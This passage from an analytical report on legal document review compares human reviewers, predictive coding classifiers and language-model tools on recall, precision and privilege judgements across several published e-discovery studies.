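Keeling later moved to the law firm Redgrave and led its 2026 test on documents about opioid painkillers. Keeling's *Results Are In* reports that 24 people worked for about 1,123 hours on the test and read 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, in the order set by predictive coding software. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole set and marked 73 responsive.

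Cormack and Grossman calculate that, by the expert's standard, the software gave the reviewers 97.2% of the responsive documents in the sample (71 of 73), but only 64% (47) remained after the reviewers made their decisions. The reviewers rejected about a third of the responsive documents they saw, compared with 4.6% in Project A.

Precision also rose much more, from about 9% to 39.2%. It started so low because the software had selected about three-quarters of the set. F2 rose from about 0.34 to 0.57, so in this case the check improved the result even when recall counts double. A very loose selection leaves reviewers many irrelevant documents to remove. Project A's classifier had already excluded most of the irrelevant documents, so its reviewers could improve the selection less.

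The expert also rejected 61% of the documents that the reviewers had kept. If the reviewers had simply been stricter than he was, he would have accepted nearly everything they kept, so they must have understood the request differently. The test's definition of responsiveness was demanding, because a document had to contain evidence of compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard of federal requirements, and mentioning opioid sales was not enough. Project A's reviewers agreed more closely with its experts, perhaps because experts had written their protocol and corrected their work as they went.

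A human check also cut recall in Cormack and Grossman's 2017 simulation with professional assessors. The software's full list of documents averaged 94% recall and 6% precision. When a single assessor decided which of them to keep, recall fell to 55% and precision rose to 81%.

When a second assessor settled the disagreements with the software, recall rose back to 64%. This took only about 750 extra judgements per search, on top of about 23,000.

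Similarly, in Project A, if someone whose judgement matched the experts' had reread the 218 documents that the reviewers removed from the sample and restored the 57 responsive ones, recall would have returned to 75%. Precision would have been 1,247 / 1,441, or 86.5%, slightly better than the check achieved on its own. This is the best case, because it assumes the experts are always right. It would also have meant rereading nearly 14% of a selection of millions of documents.

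### Did the whole production reach 92.7% recall?

In their 2021 reply, Keeling and colleagues argue that 71.57% understates what the other side received. They estimate that the complete production in Project A had a recall of 92.7%.

Their estimate uses two further samples. A control set, drawn early in the review, indicated that the documents eligible for predictive coding included 3,448,540 responsive ones. A null set, drawn from the documents left out of the production, indicated that 251,551 responsive documents remained there. They treat the difference as produced:

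(3,448,540 − 251,551) / 3,448,540 = 92.7%

If the cut-off had left out a quarter of the responsive documents, as intended, about 862,135 should have been below it. Keeling and colleagues attribute the gap of 610,584 mainly to document families, because the company had to produce any non-privileged document below the cut-off that belonged to the same family as one above it. They also mention differences between the estimated and actual distribution of the documents.

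Even if the 92.7% figure is right, it doesn't measure the effect of the human check, because the family rule would have added the same attachments without any human review. A fair comparison would apply the rule to the classifier's selection with and without the check, and the check could still only remove documents.

The subtraction also assumes that every responsive document outside the null set was produced to the other side. Keeling and colleagues describe the null set as a check on documents that scored below the cut-off and were not reviewed. If it covered only those, it left out the responsive documents that reviewers saw and rejected. The sample implies that there were about 118,000 of these, and subtracting them lowers recall to about 89%. That is still high, and some of the rejected documents may have been produced anyway with their families.

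In the Redgrave test, the same kind of omission made a far greater difference. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the review team used the standard check, sampling the documents it hadn't read, and estimated its recall at 100%. The random sample of the whole set put recall at 64%. The software had given the reviewers nearly all the responsive documents, so almost none remained among the unread ones. The losses came from the reviewers' own decisions, which the check didn't cover.

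As in the Irish elusion tests, the people who read a null set may be too strict. One reason, according to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, is that they know every document in front of them has already been classed as irrelevant. If the null-set reviewers in Project A recognised only half of the responsive documents they read, about 503,000 responsive documents remained in the null set and recall was at most 85%.

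Sampling error in the control set can't explain the jump from 75% to 92.7%. Judging by the numbers, the control set appears to be the 1,596-document test sample in the original article. With 525 responsive documents, the 75% estimate has a margin of error of about four points either way. Most of the gap must therefore come from family members, a different standard in the null set or error in the null-set estimate. Keeling and colleagues don't report how many responsive family members the company produced from below the cut-off, which would help narrow this down.

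The family rule also brings in irrelevant attachments, so the 92.7% recall and the 85.98% precision describe different sets of documents. The precision figure comes from documents that scored above the cut-off and that people had reviewed. The complete production had 3,995,566 documents, and the estimated 3,196,989 responsive ones make up 80% of it. Some of the remaining 800,000 or so came from outside the predictive coding process and may also have been responsive, so the precision of the whole production is unknown.

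Lawyers could run a more direct test by looking up the 525 responsive documents in the control set and counting how many went to the other side. The count should be about 487 at 92.7% recall, compared with about 376 at 71.57%. The only condition is that the reviewers must have judged those documents afresh, without seeing the earlier labels. The count would reflect every step of the process: the classifier, the reviewers and the family rule.

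### Do people find important documents better?

Most responsive documents are unimportant. Keeling and colleagues cite a survey of large companies, using 2008 data, in which major cases that went to trial averaged almost 5 million produced pages. Lawyers marked only 4,772 of those pages as exhibits. A review could therefore have high recall and still miss the few documents that decide the case.

To see how predictive coding handles such documents, Keeling and colleagues looked up the classifier's scores for 1,015 documents that lawyers in Project A had used as exhibits at depositions (sworn interviews of witnesses before trial). The scores run from 0 to 100 and reflect how closely a document resembles the responsive ones. A score of 50 does not mean a 50% chance of being responsive.

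| Scores of the 1,015 exhibits | |
|---|---|
| Median | 95.09 |
| Mean | 79.4 |
| Standard deviation | 27.87 |
| Lowest and highest | 1.31 and 100 |
| 90 or above | 590 exhibits (58%) |
| Below 90 | 425 exhibits (42%) |

Keeling and colleagues had expected far more exhibits to score above 90. They conclude that predictive coding can't reliably find the most important documents and that "humans are better at identifying the documents that really matter".

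The data include no comparison with human reviewers, because nobody gave a group of them the same collection and counted how many of the 1,015 exhibits they picked out. Lawyers chose the exhibits, so if the exhibit list is the answer key, lawyers found 100% of the important documents by definition. The study also doesn't report how many of the exhibits the first-level reviewers had marked responsive. Those reviewers removed 4.6% of the responsive documents in the sample, and they may have rejected some future exhibits.

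The lawyers who chose the exhibits also had a different job from the reviewers. They were preparing to question particular witnesses, presumably after months on the case, and they could search the production with software. A contract reviewer who spends a minute on each document may not share any advantage they had.

The classifier also had a different task. Its training labels marked whether documents were responsive, not whether they were important. An ordinary price list might score 99 because its wording closely matches hundreds of responsive documents, while a short message in which a manager admits to a secret agreement might share few of those words and score 70. That order would be right for responsiveness, even though the message is more important. A classifier trained on documents that lawyers had marked as important might rank importance better, although it would have far fewer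 examples to learn from.

A score of 70 doesn't mean the classifier missed the document, either. Reviewers read documents above the cut-off, and a cut-off that captures 75% of the responsive documents could be well below 90. Keeling and colleagues don't give the cut-off score or say how many exhibits fell below it, which would be more informative than the 42%. The cut-off should leave out a quarter of all responsive documents, so the classifier did better on important documents than on responsive ones in general if less than a quarter of the exhibits fell below the cut-off, and worse if more did.

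The classifier did rank exhibits highly as a group. Very few documents in the collection scored above 90, but more than half the exhibits did. A lawyer looking for likely exhibits would do much better to start at the top of the ranking than to open documents at random.

Some exhibits scored low. The mean and median imply that the 425 exhibits below 90 averaged between about 51 and 59. One scored 1.31, too low for any practical cut-off to select. A party that relied on the classifier alone would have produced it only if another document in its family had scored high enough. This supports a narrower version of the paper's warning, that a cut-off based on responsiveness can exclude documents that lawyers later want to use.

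The scores may understate the problem. A document usually has to pass the review before the other side's lawyers can choose it as an exhibit, and low-scoring documents were less likely to pass. If the classifier scored some important documents so low that nobody found them, they are not among the 1,015.

### How to test the claim

Researchers could test the claim on a finished case by mixing known exhibits with other documents, for instance 100 exhibits in a batch of 10,000. A simple random sample of that size would contain only about one exhibit, because the 1,015 exhibits make up roughly one in 10,000 of the documents in Project A. The researchers should also add important documents that nobody found during the case. Lawyers who know how the case turned out could look for these by reading everything that a few central people wrote in the decisive weeks, whatever score the classifier gave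 it.

First-level reviewers who had never worked on the case would then use only the protocol to choose the 500 documents they thought most important. Two classifiers would each choose 500 from the same batch, one trained on responsiveness and the other on examples of important documents from elsewhere in the collection. The test would compare the three finding rates. If the reviewers found 80 of the 100 exhibits and the better classifier found 50, the claim would hold for that case.

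A second experiment could show why some exhibits scored low. One possible reason is context outside the documents. The sales manager's "sure — let's do it!" would probably get a very low score, but once the competitor had testified about the telephone call, the customers' lawyers would want to show the manager the email and ask what he had agreed to. Other low scores might have more ordinary causes. Lawyers may use an organisation chart only to establish who reported to whom, and some important documents may be worded unusually, though any attentive reader would recognise the topic.

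To separate these explanations, researchers could ask two groups of lawyers new to the case which documents looked important among 200 low-scoring exhibits and 200 other documents with similar scores. Both groups would receive the requests and the protocol, and the second would also receive a summary of the witnesses' testimony. Suppose the first group picked 60 of the exhibits and the second picked 140, while each picked about 20 of the other documents. The testimony would then account for about 80 of the exhibits, and the equal numbers among the other documents would show that the summary hadn't simply made the second group readier to call any document important. If both groups instead picked 140 exhibits, the text was enough to show that those exhibits mattered, and the classifier failed to use it.

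Some of those 80 documents might have needed only an attachment or an earlier message to be recognised. A third group, given each document's family and thread but no testimony, would show how many could have been recognised from context within the document set.

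## How do language models compare with human reviewers?

A classifier learns from reviewers' decisions and may copy their mistakes. A language model works from written instructions, so it could in principle do better than the reviewers it replaces. The two fullest tests that scored a language model and first-level reviewers on the same documents are from 2024 and 2026. In both, the model found far more of the responsive documents than the reviewers did, but it also marked more documents wrongly. Another 2026 test, on a company's response to a subpoena, shows most clearly which documents the software handles badly.

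### A closed subpoena case

In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and two colleagues at the law firm Redgrave ran Relativity's tool on documents from a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. They understood that the tool was using the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The final article, in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), reports recall of 83.9% and precision of 84.7%. An earlier draft reported recall of 89%.

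The team adapted the original review protocol into a prompt and tried it on 50 documents. The tool and the original reviewers disagreed on six of them, and the two lawyers who had led the original review agreed with the tool on five. But the tool was treating some industry terms as enough to make a document responsive, so the team revised the prompt to prevent this. In a second batch of 50, there were ten disagreements, and the lawyers agreed with the tool on four. The team revised the prompt again because of a single keyword, then ran the tool on 1,600 emails, attachments and similar files, which took about 35 minutes.

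To create the reference standard, the same two lawyers divided the 1,600 documents between them and judged each one again. They were told not to defer to the tool or the original reviewers, but the article doesn't say whether they could see the answers either had given. Only one lawyer read each document, so nobody knows how often the two would have disagreed.

| Tool's answer | Documents | Lawyers: responsive | Lawyers: not responsive |
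|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 | 85 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 | 299 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 | 590 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 | 60 |
| Error | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 1,600 | 559 | 1,041 |

The published scores count only the documents in the first row as marked responsive. Adding the borderline documents raises recall to 96.2% and lowers precision to 58.4%. The tool was nearly always right when it gave a definite no. Of the 90 responsive documents it missed, 78 were borderline or the tool had failed to process them. If someone had read all 384 documents in those two groups and judged them as the two lawyers did, recall would have reached 97.9%, with a precision of 86.6%. None of these figures covers the roughly 6% of files that the team excluded beforehand because they had no text, too little or too much.

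The article also concludes that the tool found responsive documents about as well as the original reviewers and produced fewer false positives, but it doesn't give the reviewers' recall or precision. If the reviewers' own decisions had been the answer key, they would have automatically scored 100% and the tool could not have beaten them. Having the lead lawyers judge the documents again avoids this problem, but comparing the tool with the reviewers still requires the reviewers' scores.

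### Sorting documents by issue

Reviewers often also tag documents by issue, so that lawyers can later find everything on one part of the case. The Redgrave team had the tool apply the ten tags that reviewers had used most. The tool and the reviewers differed on at least one of these tags for 380 of the 1,600 documents. The lead lawyers agreed entirely with the tool on 167 of these documents, entirely with the reviewers on 126, and partly with each on 87.

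For three of the issues, the article gives enough counts to score the reviewers too, assuming they were right whenever they and the tool made the same decision. On Issue 8, for example, the reviewers tagged 101 documents. The tool also tagged 47 of these, and the lead lawyers upheld another 11, so the reviewers' precision was 58 / 101, or 57%.

| | Tool's recall | Tool's precision | Reviewers' recall | Reviewers' precision |
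|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 100% | 18% | 88% | 56% |
| Issue 3 | 89% | 64% | 83% | 67% |
| Issue 8 | 82% | 100% | 95% | 57% |

Some of the tool's scores here differ from the article's percentages because those percentages don't match its counts. The article appears to have swapped recall and precision for Issue 3, and it reports 75% recall for Issue 8, but its counts give 82%.

The reviewers' F1 score was much higher than the tool's on Issue 1 (0.68 to 0.31), level with it on Issue 3, and lower on Issue 8 (0.72 to 0.90). Issue 1 covered only documents from 2023. The tool had no access to the files' dates, so it also tagged documents on the right subject from other years. On Issue 5, where the relevant documents were mostly spreadsheets and charts, the tool tagged 23 documents and the reviewers tagged 57, with only 13 in common.

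The tool did worst on the company's workpapers, a type of record specific to its industry. The team had drawn a sample of 200 workpapers but stopped after trying the issue tags on some of them. When the lawyers first collected the workpapers, they added cover pages to explain them to reviewers. The tool treated each cover page as a separate document and couldn't use it to interpret the workpaper behind it. It also couldn't follow links to supporting documents, had trouble distinguishing completed forms from blank templates, and couldn't detect whether a box was ticked.

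### The opioid test

Redgrave's test on the opioid documents, published in June 2026, scores people and a language model against the same expert. Keeling doesn't name the model behind Relativity's tool.

| | Recall | 95% interval | Precision | 95% interval | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model tool | 87.7% | 77.9–94.2% | 28.6% | 22.8–35.0% | 18 |
| Reviewers with predictive coding | 64.4% | 52.3–75.3% | 39.2% | 30.4–48.4% | 1,123 |

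The difference in recall is too large to be sampling error, while the intervals for precision overlap. Cimplifi, which supplied the reviewers, says in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that they didn't know they were in a study. It also calls the exercise a baseline and says it adds quality control and expert oversight in real engagements. A client paying for that might therefore get better results than 64%.

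Cormack and Grossman don't think the figures show that the language model is better. Reviewers made the final decision on the documents that predictive coding selected, but nobody filtered the language model's output. If the same reviewers had also had to approve the model's selections, its recall would have been 59.5%, slightly below the 64% from predictive coding. The reviewers, the lawyer who wrote the prompt and the expert also understood responsiveness differently, so a tool could score well simply because its prompt was closer to the expert's reading of the request.

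This is a good argument that the technology doesn't explain the whole difference, but it matters less to a firm deciding whether to hire first-level reviewers. The firm wants to know whose decisions will match its senior lawyer's, and a lawyer may find it easier to correct one prompt than the habits of 24 people.

The result also depends on where the tool draws the line. Its 87.7% recall counts marginal documents and processing errors as responsive. Cormack and Grossman also tried a strict setting, which counts only documents the tool called responsive or highly responsive, and measured each set of decisions by its overlap with the expert's. Overlap (J) converts directly into F1:

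F1 = 2J / (1 + J)

| Decisions compared with the expert's | Overlap | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, strict | 42.1% | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on 2,000 reviewer decisions | 36.1% | 0.53 |
| First-level reviewers | 32.2% | 0.49 |
| Language model, loose | 27.5% | 0.43 |

The tool agreed with the expert less than the reviewers did at the setting that produced the headline results, but more than they did at the strict setting. Its agreement with the expert at the strict setting was also higher than the agreement between any two sets of professional reviewers in the older studies that Cormack and Grossman list, where overlaps were 16% to 35%. The expert found only 73 responsive documents in his sample, so the order in this table could be partly due to chance. Cormack and Grossman add that users have no principled way to choose between the tool's two settings.

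After finishing his blind review, the expert looked again at 151 documents that he had rejected but the tool had marked responsive, this time with the tool's reasons and quotations. He changed ten to responsive and six to borderline. Cameron calculates that the expert's first reading had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. But nobody asked him to recheck the documents he had marked responsive, and no other expert checked his changes. The tool's fluent explanations may have persuaded him to change some of the ten wrongly.

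### GPT-4 in a live lawsuit

The earliest detailed comparison is the 2024 test by Omrani and colleagues, who gave their prototype only the initial review protocol. Senior lawyers on the case judged 547 sampled documents, and the researchers used their judgements to estimate results for the 118,534 documents that first-level reviewers had already coded. Readers can use the counts to calculate the share that each marked responsive.

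| | Share marked responsive | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level reviewers | 27% | 55% | 91% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 96% | 60% | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 61% | 89% | 61% | 0.72 |

By the senior lawyers' standard, about 45% of the documents were responsive. The reviewers marked far fewer as responsive, and GPT-4 marked far more, at 72%. Marking 72% of the documents at random would have given a recall of 72% and a precision of 45%. GPT-4 did better than that, so it was certainly using the text, but part of its lead in recall came from marking so many documents as responsive. A company that used GPT-4's answers without a further check would have handed over about 34,000 irrelevant documents, compared with about 3,000 if it had used the reviewers' answers.

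The sample contained 212 documents on which GPT-4 and the reviewers disagreed. The senior lawyers sided with the reviewers on 114 and with GPT-4 on 98, which Omrani and colleagues describe as a roughly even split. In the full set, about 97% of the disagreements were documents that GPT-4 had accepted and the reviewers had rejected. The senior lawyers read 90 of these and found 38 responsive. Some 23,000 of the 24,000 responsive documents that the reviewers supposedly missed are extrapolated from those 38. Sampling error in the count of 38 could put the reviewers' recall anywhere from about 49% to 61%, still far below GPT-4's.

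The senior lawyers saw the reviewers' decisions and GPT-4's output before making their own, which could have influenced them in either direction. In the opioid test, the expert changed only about one in ten of his decisions after seeing the tool's reasons, counting the moves to borderline. An effect of that size would not account for 38 documents out of 90, though it might be larger in people who see the reasons before deciding. The lawyers also accepted nearly all the decisions on which GPT-4 and the reviewers agreed, and seeing that agreement may have discouraged them from questioning the answer.

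### Did GPT-4 miss the key documents?

The first-level reviewers had coded 9,204 documents as key, meaning highly responsive. GPT-4 read 1,599 of them and rejected 75. The senior lawyers checked 74 of those 75 and found 33 responsive. For all the key documents, that implies

9,204 × (75 / 1,599) × (33 / 74) ≈ 193

GPT-4 would therefore have missed about 190, or 2.6%, of the documents that a reviewer had called key and a senior lawyer considered at least responsive. GPT-4 Turbo, though newer, cheaper and slightly more precise overall, would have missed about 590, or 8.5%.

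The senior lawyers judged only whether these documents were responsive, so the 190 may include few that mattered to the case. They also found that about a fifth of the documents the reviewers had called key were not responsive. The test can't measure how many important documents the reviewers missed, because it began with the reviewers' own list. If GPT-4 recognised a damaging email that a reviewer had rejected, the test would count it only as one more responsive document.

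### Other tests

In an earlier test with Relativity, reported in Sidley's *Replacing Attorney Review* (2024), GPT-4 judged 500 responsive and 1,000 unresponsive documents from a closed investigation into possible illegal payments to physicians. It was right on about seven in ten. That figure alone is little evidence of skill, because a reviewer who marked every document unresponsive would have been right on two-thirds. GPT-4's confidence was more informative. It was right about 85% of the time when it was confident that a document contained nothing relevant and 84% when it was confident that a document was responsive, but only 64.5% on documents it scored as doubtful.

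Pasternak reports in *GenAI Document Review Surpasses Human Performance on Real World Litigation Data* that Everlaw's tool, in the company's own test, did about as well on four sets of documents from real cases as human reviewers generally do. Only one set allowed a direct comparison, and there the tool's recall was 36% higher than the first-level reviewers'.

Published scores are even higher for systems that divide the work among several models. The vendor Syllo reports an estimated recall of 99.4% and precision of 95.56% from a commercial lawsuit in which its system applied more than 25 issue codes to 100,000 documents. These figures are impressive even for self-reported results, but they don't show how well people would have done on the same documents.

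### What kinds of mistake do the models make?

The best-documented cause is missing context from elsewhere in the document set. The dates for Issue 1 and the cover pages for the workpapers were in the company's files, but the tool didn't receive them with the text it was judging. Sidley's test had the same problem with responsive attachments, families and short messages. The Redgrave team suggests filtering documents by date before running the tool, or merging each cover page with its workpaper so that the tool receives them together.

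Other errors arose because the model lacked guidance that the reviewers had. Sidley traced many of GPT-4's doubtful scores to points that its lawyers had explained to reviewers during the original review. Once the team added those points to the prompt, far fewer documents fell into the doubtful range, and both recall and precision rose. This context came from outside the documents, but the lawyers could write it down. In the subpoena case, the two lead lawyers worked with a log of reviewers' questions and answers, while the tool's prompt came from the protocol with only minor changes, so missing guidance may also explain some of the tool's mistakes.

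None of these tests measures errors caused by unrecorded events, such as the telephone call before the sales manager's "sure — let's do it!" In the subpoena case, the two lawyers wrote down their reasons for every document, so their notes may reveal some of these errors. Someone with access to the notes could go through the 85 documents that the tool wrongly marked responsive and the 90 it missed, and count how often the lawyers' reason depended on a fact from outside the files.

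Models also misapply instructions. The opioid test's definition of responsiveness was demanding, and after seeing the tool's reasons, the expert stood by his rejection of 135 of the 151 documents he reread. If he was right, the tool had applied the definition too broadly to most of them. The prompt is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the model misapplied a clear rule or the rule was worded too loosely.

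Models sometimes label a document relevant because it contains words from the request. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models with human judges on 4,222 short passages from the web. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 labelled 53% of the passages relevant, compared with 33% for the judges. The passages that models wrongly accepted tended to contain more of the search query's words than those they correctly rejected.

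The researchers then inserted the query into passages of random words. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant. It made fewer such mistakes when the prompt asked it to explain its answer or consider how useful the passage would be. GPT-4o was largely unaffected, but inserting the query into real but irrelevant passages affected every model more.

The subpoena case apparently used GPT-4o from the same month, and the tool relied too much on industry terms until the team revised the prompt twice. Recognising random words as nonsense is much easier than recognising that a sensible business email with the right vocabulary has nothing to do with the subpoena. Alaofi and colleagues point out that word matching misleads people too. A tired reviewer may mark an email responsive because it contains a familiar term.

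A few failures were technical. In the subpoena test, 26 documents produced an error on the first run, and 16 still did after a rerun. Nine of the 16 were responsive, a much higher rate than in the whole sample, so a firm that treated errors as rejections would miss more responsive documents than the small number of errors suggests. One of the initial errors occurred because the software could not find the model's quotation in the document.

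### Where do people still do better?

People still do better on documents whose meaning depends on a date, a cover page or the layout of a form, at least when the software reads only extracted text. They have this advantage because they see material the model doesn't, and it would shrink if vendors supplied that material. Reviewers can also ask a senior lawyer what an instruction means. Sidley called that "a uniquely human task", but none of these tests gave the model a way to ask.

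First-level reviewers are no longer better than language models at finding responsive material among ordinary emails and text documents. GPT-4 was already better at this in 2024, with less background on the case. The reviewers' higher precision is harder to interpret, because they also marked far fewer documents as responsive than the model did in both direct comparisons. A fair test would set the model's threshold so that it found the same share of responsive documents as the reviewers, and then compare precision. Results from the strict setting in the opioid test suggest that the reviewers' lead in precision might then disappear, but Cormack and Grossman's article doesn't state the model's precision at that setting.

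Researchers have tested generative tools under only a few of the conditions that matter. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which treats electronic discovery as the one area of legal AI with a real body of evidence, says measurements of these tools "occupy a small region in a large space of conditions". The subpoena, opioid, live-lawsuit and Sidley tests all used Relativity's software or an early version of it, and Keeling co-wrote the reports on three of them. The models named in the reports date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are much more capable. None of the four tests compared an agent that can search the whole document set with people who can do the same.

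None of these studies had people and a model pick out the most important documents from the same set and scored both against lawyers who knew how the case had ended. Cameron notes that the opioid test measured only yes-or-no labels, although the same software also offers summaries and chronologies. A chronology has no simple answer key, so nobody can measure its recall in the same way, and a lawyer who relies on one to understand the case has no comparable evidence of how much it leaves out.

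## Why is legal privilege hard to judge from the text?

Even when a language model correctly marks an email as responsive, meaning the other side asked for it, the company may withhold it if it is privileged. Privilege depends less on the email's topic than on who wrote it, in what role, for what purpose and who else saw it. Relevance also depends on a document's circumstances, but privilege is harder to judge from the text because an ordinary business email usually shows its topic, often without showing whether the person answering was giving legal advice.

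### Which facts make a document privileged?

US law protects lawyers' work in two main ways. *Separating the Privileged Wheat from the Chaff* (Keeling, Huber-Fliflet and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual elements of attorney-client privilege, which covers communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of obtaining or giving legal advice, if they intend to keep the communications confidential and do so. Work-product protection covers material that someone prepared because they expected litigation. *When AI Meets Privilege* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) points out that the author need not be a lawyer, since Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3) extends the protection to work by a "party or its representative".

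Showing a privileged document to an outsider normally ends the privilege. One exception is a common-interest agreement, which lets parties with a shared legal interest, such as two defendants in the same lawsuit, exchange advice without losing the privilege.

| Condition | Fact the reviewer needs | Where it may be found |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer took part as a lawyer | The person's qualification, and their role in this exchange | A staff list for the qualification; often only the people involved know the role |
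| The purpose was legal advice | What the writer wanted to know | Earlier messages, or an unrecorded conversation |
| The message stayed confidential | Whom each recipient worked for, and who saw it later | Headers and forwarded copies; showing someone a screen leaves no record |
| Someone expected litigation (work product only) | When the company began to expect a lawsuit, and whether that was why the author wrote | The lawyers' own files, or the author's account |
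| A common-interest agreement covered any sharing | Who had joined the agreement, and when | A contract in the lawyers' files, or an oral understanding |

Privilege is hardest to judge when in-house lawyers are involved, because they often give business advice too. Keeling and his co-authors measured this in documents from three legal matters. Documents containing the email domain of an outside law firm were privileged 81% to 93% of the time. In the largest matter, documents containing the email addresses of junior and mid-level in-house lawyers were privileged 69% to 94% of the time. Documents found by searching for the general counsel, the company's most senior lawyer, were privileged only 47% of the time in one matter and 44% in another, partly because general counsels also receive marketing emails and news alerts.

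Privilege can also depend on which law applies. Under federal common law, the sales manager's request for advice from a company lawyer would generally be privileged. Some states protect only communications with the "control group", meaning the company's final decision-makers and their top advisers, and he might not belong to it.

In February 2026, a court in New York ruled on documents that the defendant in a criminal case, *United States v. Heppner*, had created with a public AI tool and later shared with his lawyers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Privilege in the Age of AI*, the court denied protection partly because the tool's terms left him no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, and partly because no lawyer had directed him to use it. A reviewer could have read every word of the documents without learning either fact. Morgan Lewis thinks the ruling departs from recent civil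 cases on work product, so lawyers who know all the facts may still disagree about whether such documents are protected.

### One email with four possible histories

Suppose the sales manager writes to Dana, the general counsel, who also sits on the company's pricing committee. He copies Tom, who uses a private email address. The message reads: "Dana, are you comfortable with the new dealer terms? Tom has the draft."

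| | Tom is a colleague working on the terms | Tom works for one of the dealers |
|---|---|---|
| The manager wanted to know if the terms were lawful | Privileged | Not privileged |
| The manager wanted to know if the margins were high enough | Not privileged | Not privileged |

The words are the same in all four cases. If 60% of such emails ask for legal advice, and 80% have a colleague in Tom's place whatever the purpose, then 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% are privileged. A reviewer who knows neither fact does best by calling them all unprivileged, and misjudges 48% of them.

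Now suppose the reviewer has a list showing whom each person works for. She can correctly reject the 20% that went to a dealer. Most of the remaining 80% are privileged, so she marks them all as privileged and is wrong about 40% of them. Her overall error rate falls to 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%. To lower it further, she would need to know what the manager wanted, which he may have explained to Dana in person.

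Lawyers can give a language model the same list. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) includes classifying the people and firms in a case in the preparation. It says this work, together with quality checks, does much to give the supervising lawyer the understanding of the tool that professional rules require.

### Classifiers trained on privilege decisions

In *The Challenge and Promise of Predictive Coding for Privilege*, Gabriel, Paskach and Sharpe (2013), who worked at the accounting firm KPMG, used software to predict whether a document had been privileged when it was written. People then checked whether a later disclosure had ended the privilege. The software looked for passages that suggested privilege, and experts reviewed those passages before retraining it. The researchers had first removed the sender and recipient lines and the standard confidentiality notices,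 so the software had no list of lawyers and could use only the names in the body of the text.

They tested it on 1,737 documents from two closed Canadian cases, of which 494 were privileged according to the reference standard. The last column gives the same overlap measure as the Verizon study.

| | Marked privileged | Recall | Precision | Overlap with reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual review | 608 | 48% | 39% | 28% |
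| Software | 1,060 | 90% | 42% | 40% |

The software found far more privileged documents than the manual review, but it also marked 61% of the set as privileged. Marking that many at random would have given 61% recall and 28% precision. The presentation also reports an adjusted result that leaves out 85 privileged documents that the manual review had missed. Leaving them out raises the manual review's recall to 58%, while the software's stays at 90%.

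Privileged documents are usually much rarer than in this test. Gabriel and colleagues put the average at 2.7% across 51 matters, which would mean 2,700 in a set of 100,000 documents. If the software made errors at the same rates as in the test, it would catch about 2,430 of them and wrongly mark some 48,000 others, for a precision of about 5%. Lawyers would have to read about half the set, and the software would still miss 270 privileged documents.

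The 2019 study compared keyword lists with a classifier on a larger scale. The lists had between 845 and 7,140 terms and included lawyers' names and email addresses, which gave the searches some of the context that the documents' text alone lacks. For each matter, a logistic regression model learned from 5,000 random documents that lawyers had labelled. The table compares the two methods' precision at the recall that the keyword list reached.

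| Matter | Documents | Share privileged | Recall | Keyword precision | Classifier precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360,531 | 13.0% | 94% | 22.7% | 30.1% |
| B | 397,289 | 3.6% | 95% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| C | 8,715,165 | 6.2% | 95% | 20.4% | 17.4% |

In Matter B, the keyword list was nearly useless, since it matched 93% of the documents. The classifier did little better, perhaps because its training sample contained only 170 privileged examples. In the other two matters, each method found documents that the other missed. The keyword list for Matter A missed 2,909 privileged documents, and the classifier could find 1,062 of them if lawyers read another 6,075 documents.

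Much of the predictive value of legal vocabulary came from the presence of lawyers in the conversation. Averaged over the three matters, 24% of the documents containing "legal" were privileged, but this fell to 7% when Keeling and colleagues removed communications with lawyers. For words beginning with "counsel", it fell from 34% to 16%. They also note that two emails with almost the same text can differ in privilege only because of who received them.

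The answer key in this study was the lawyers' original coding, and nobody measured how often a second lawyer would have agreed with it. If the original teams used the same keyword lists to choose which documents to examine for privilege, the measured recall of about 95% overstates the lists' true recall.

### Language models on White House records

The most detailed public tests of language models concern the deliberative process privilege, which falls under Exemption 5 of the US Freedom of Information Act. It lets agencies withhold internal opinions and recommendations that officials wrote before the government made a decision. Like attorney-client privilege, it depends partly on facts that may be outside the text, such as whether the writer and reader were both officials and whether the government had already decided.

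For *Using ChatGPT for the FOIA Exemption 5 Deliberative Process Privilege*, Baron, Rollings and Oard gave 1,719 paragraphs from Clinton White House documents to GPT-3.5 in 2023. They ran two of their prompts with and without information such as a memo's sender, addressee and subject line. The figures below count "possibly exempt" as a yes and every "unsure" as an error.

| Prompt | Header supplied? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
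|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain your reasoning | No | 49.8% | 44.1% | 0.468 |
| Explain your reasoning | Yes | 54.1% | 60.5% | 0.571 |
| Explain and cite case law | No | 53.5% | 48.2% | 0.507 |
| Explain and cite case law | Yes | 52.8% | 65.4% | 0.584 |

This comes close to the test missing for relevance review, which would compare results with and without context. Adding a few lines of header raised recall by 16 or 17 points without noticeably lowering precision. Baron and colleagues suggest that the header showed the model that a paragraph came from a communication within the government. The share of "unsure" answers hardly changed, and F1 rose by about the same amount whether or not the researchers counted those answers as "not exempt".

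Even with the header, GPT-3.5 did worse than a rule that marked every paragraph exempt, which would have scored 0.620. The best trained classifier in earlier work on the same records scored 0.704. The researchers had also set aside 494 passages as trivial, such as signature blocks. Any reader of the whole document could see that these were not exempt, but GPT-3.5 received each one alone, and its answers were uncertain for 45% to 66% of them, depending on the prompt.

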